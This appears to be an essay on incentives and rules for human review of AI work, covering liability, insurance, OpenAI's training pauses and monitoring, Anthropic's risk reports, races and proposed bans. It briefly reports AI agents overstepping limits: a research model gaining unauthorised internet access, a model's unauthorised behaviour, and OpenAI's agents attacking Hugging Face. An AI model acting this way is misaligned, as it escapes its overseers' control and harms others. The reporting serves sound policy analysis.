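Courts can hold a firm responsible for what its AI does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

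In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property or data, so if a supplier's AI agent deletes a company's sales records, the company still has to rely on its contract or on other laws.

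Liability makes faults more expensive for firms, so review is more likely to pay for itself. But firms benefit from any method of preventing faults, so they may buy a better automatic check instead of employing more reviewers. Liability gives them a reason to use people only where people catch faults that machines miss, or where courts accept a person's approval as evidence that the firm took care.

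Liability also has little effect on a firm that couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and human review would halve that chance for $300,000 a year. Review would prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year, which is more than it costs. But a firm worth $20 million can lose at most $20 million, so review would reduce its own expected losses by only $100,000 a year. The firm will skip review unless someone else requires it.

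An insurer could give firms a reason to review their AI's work by cutting the premium by $500,000 for those that do. If it charged every firm the same premium, even the large firm would lose its reason to pay for review. And unless the law made insurance compulsory, the small firm might prefer not to buy it.

Insurers were still divided in 2026 over whether to cover losses caused by AI. Since January of that year, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm involving generative AI from general liability cover. Specialist insurers, meanwhile, have begun to offer cover. In 2025, Armilla started selling policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than they did when the insurer assessed them. Such policies give companies a reason to make their tools measurably reliable, whether or not a person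 reviews the output.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering AI failures, because many customers may use the same model. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, and the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If all the failures come from one shared flaw, it will receive no claims in most years and 1,000 in about one year in a hundred. The average is the same, but the second pattern could bankrupt the insurer. Where insurers exclude these losses, large firms have more reason to keep people involved, while small ones may take the risk.

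### What AI companies impose on themselves

OpenAI's own rules delayed its work several times in 2026. In August it slowed the development of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Later, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

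During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, which they didn't, a year's worth of progress would have taken just under 13 months.

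Monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes automated tools designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would therefore get about 17% less other work done. If its computing power tripled every year, it would make up the difference in two months, so the monitoring would delay progress once rather than slow it permanently.

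In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current rules. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before its public release. If each review took two weeks, they would delay the public release by four weeks, whether the model went on to take a million actions or a billion. Such reviews slow deployment far less than approving each action would. The review before staff use matters more for a takeoff, because it delays when a model can start helping to build its successor.

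OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

A company can also weaken its own rules. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders may reject its advice. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the same version lets the company change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

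Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). METR's reviewers were less sure about those safeguards. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

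The current low risk gives Anthropic no reason to slow down, but it depends on the models' limited abilities and so becomes less reassuring with each better model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If abilities keep rising, Anthropic will have to improve its safeguards, slow down or accept more risk.

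### Races between companies and countries

Competition makes all these rules harder to keep. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

Governments face a similar problem. Chan and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could turn a country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or attack that country to prevent this. A government that believes this warning will hesitate to slow its own companies. Economic rivalry matters too. Supporters of the EU's delay defended it as a way to protect European competitiveness.

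A rule that applies to every company removes much of the competitive pressure to drop human review. An insurer that alone has to add a $30 review to a $100 job will lose customers, but if every insurer has to add it, customers pay more and no insurer loses business to a less careful rival. Such a rule can also bind foreign companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU. A German bank lending to German households is therefore unlikely to lose business because of laxer rules in Singapore, but a German engineering firm that exports most of its products could still lose sales abroad.

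This also gives companies a reason to ask for rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to help pace AI development through incentives, monitoring and international cooperation. The leading companies have signed a joint letter on "Pacing the Frontier", though Axios observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping.

Customers and governments also fear failures, so a reputation for safety can be valuable. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents helped prompt a US Senate hearing on rogue AI in September, where METR's president testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and what they changed afterwards. It also describes a renewed EU push for a global agreement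 through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

The reply to the race argument is weaker between countries, because nobody can force a powerful state to join an agreement or stay in it. Rivals do sometimes agree, as when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country gave up any economic growth by doing so. A promise to keep human approval in factories and laboratories would require them to give up much more, and breaches would be harder to detect.

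### Handing over decisions, or banning superintelligence

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much power people should ever give up to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. According to Newsweek, Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car.

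Vaccaro and colleagues found that a human veto tends to make results worse where AI is better than people, which is a serious argument for delegating some decisions. But people who hand over political or military power may be unable to take it back, even if the AI later turns out to be wrong. Someone could hold either view and still let AI drive cars or repair software without approval, so the dispute is poor evidence that companies will keep people checking ordinary work.

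The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September, would go much further than requiring human approval. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

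Supporters can argue that a ban would take effect before the danger appears, while it may still be possible to prevent it. A ban would also apply to every American developer, so no company would lose to a domestic rival by obeying. Reason magazine objects that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The narrower ban has a similar problem, because AI companies already rely on AI, so lawmakers would have to decide how much AI help to allow. Either ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue.

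Neither has become law. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. If the narrower ban passed and the government enforced it, it could slow a takeoff more than Article 14 would, because it would apply directly to AI research.

### How long rules could delay growth

Exemptions for countries and exemptions for sectors have different effects. Take countries first, and suppose that strict approval rules hold growth to 3% a year wherever they apply, while exempt countries grow by 30%. World output is the sum of what all countries produce, so the exempt ones gradually come to dominate it, much as autonomous firms did in the earlier nine-year example:

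| Exempt countries' share of world output at the start | Time until world growth passes 15% a year |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4 years |
| 10% | 8 years |
| 1% | 19 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years |

The United States and China each produce well over 10% of world output. If either did not adopt strict rules, strict rules everywhere else would delay very fast world growth by less than a decade. If only a small country were exempt, the delay might be much longer than the table suggests, because that country would need chips, energy and raw materials that others could refuse to sell. But countries with strict rules might abandon them once they saw others growing ten times as fast.

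Sector rules can hold back growth for longer, because cheap software can't easily replace a doctor or a school. Suppose the law requires detailed approvals in sectors that account for 30% of spending, such as health, education and finance, and this keeps their output fixed. Even if every other sector became infinitely productive, total output could rise to only 3.3 times its starting level if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 0.5. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach that limit in about five years. The limit would be 1.7 times if σ were 0.3 and 17 times if it were 0.7. Letting people move into the restricted sectors, or approve work in larger batches, would raise the limit.

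Existing rules are much looser than those in either example. Article 14 allows autonomous AI, California's rule covers only refusals of care, and OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks. Together they seem likely to delay an acceleration by months, not decades. A delay of ten years or more would probably require the United States, China and most other large economies to demand detailed approvals, either in AI research or across a large part of the economy, and to keep demanding them as the cost rose. A serious accident could make that more likely. Legislatures can change these rules quickly: the EU took only about nine months to turn its proposal for looser deadlines into law.
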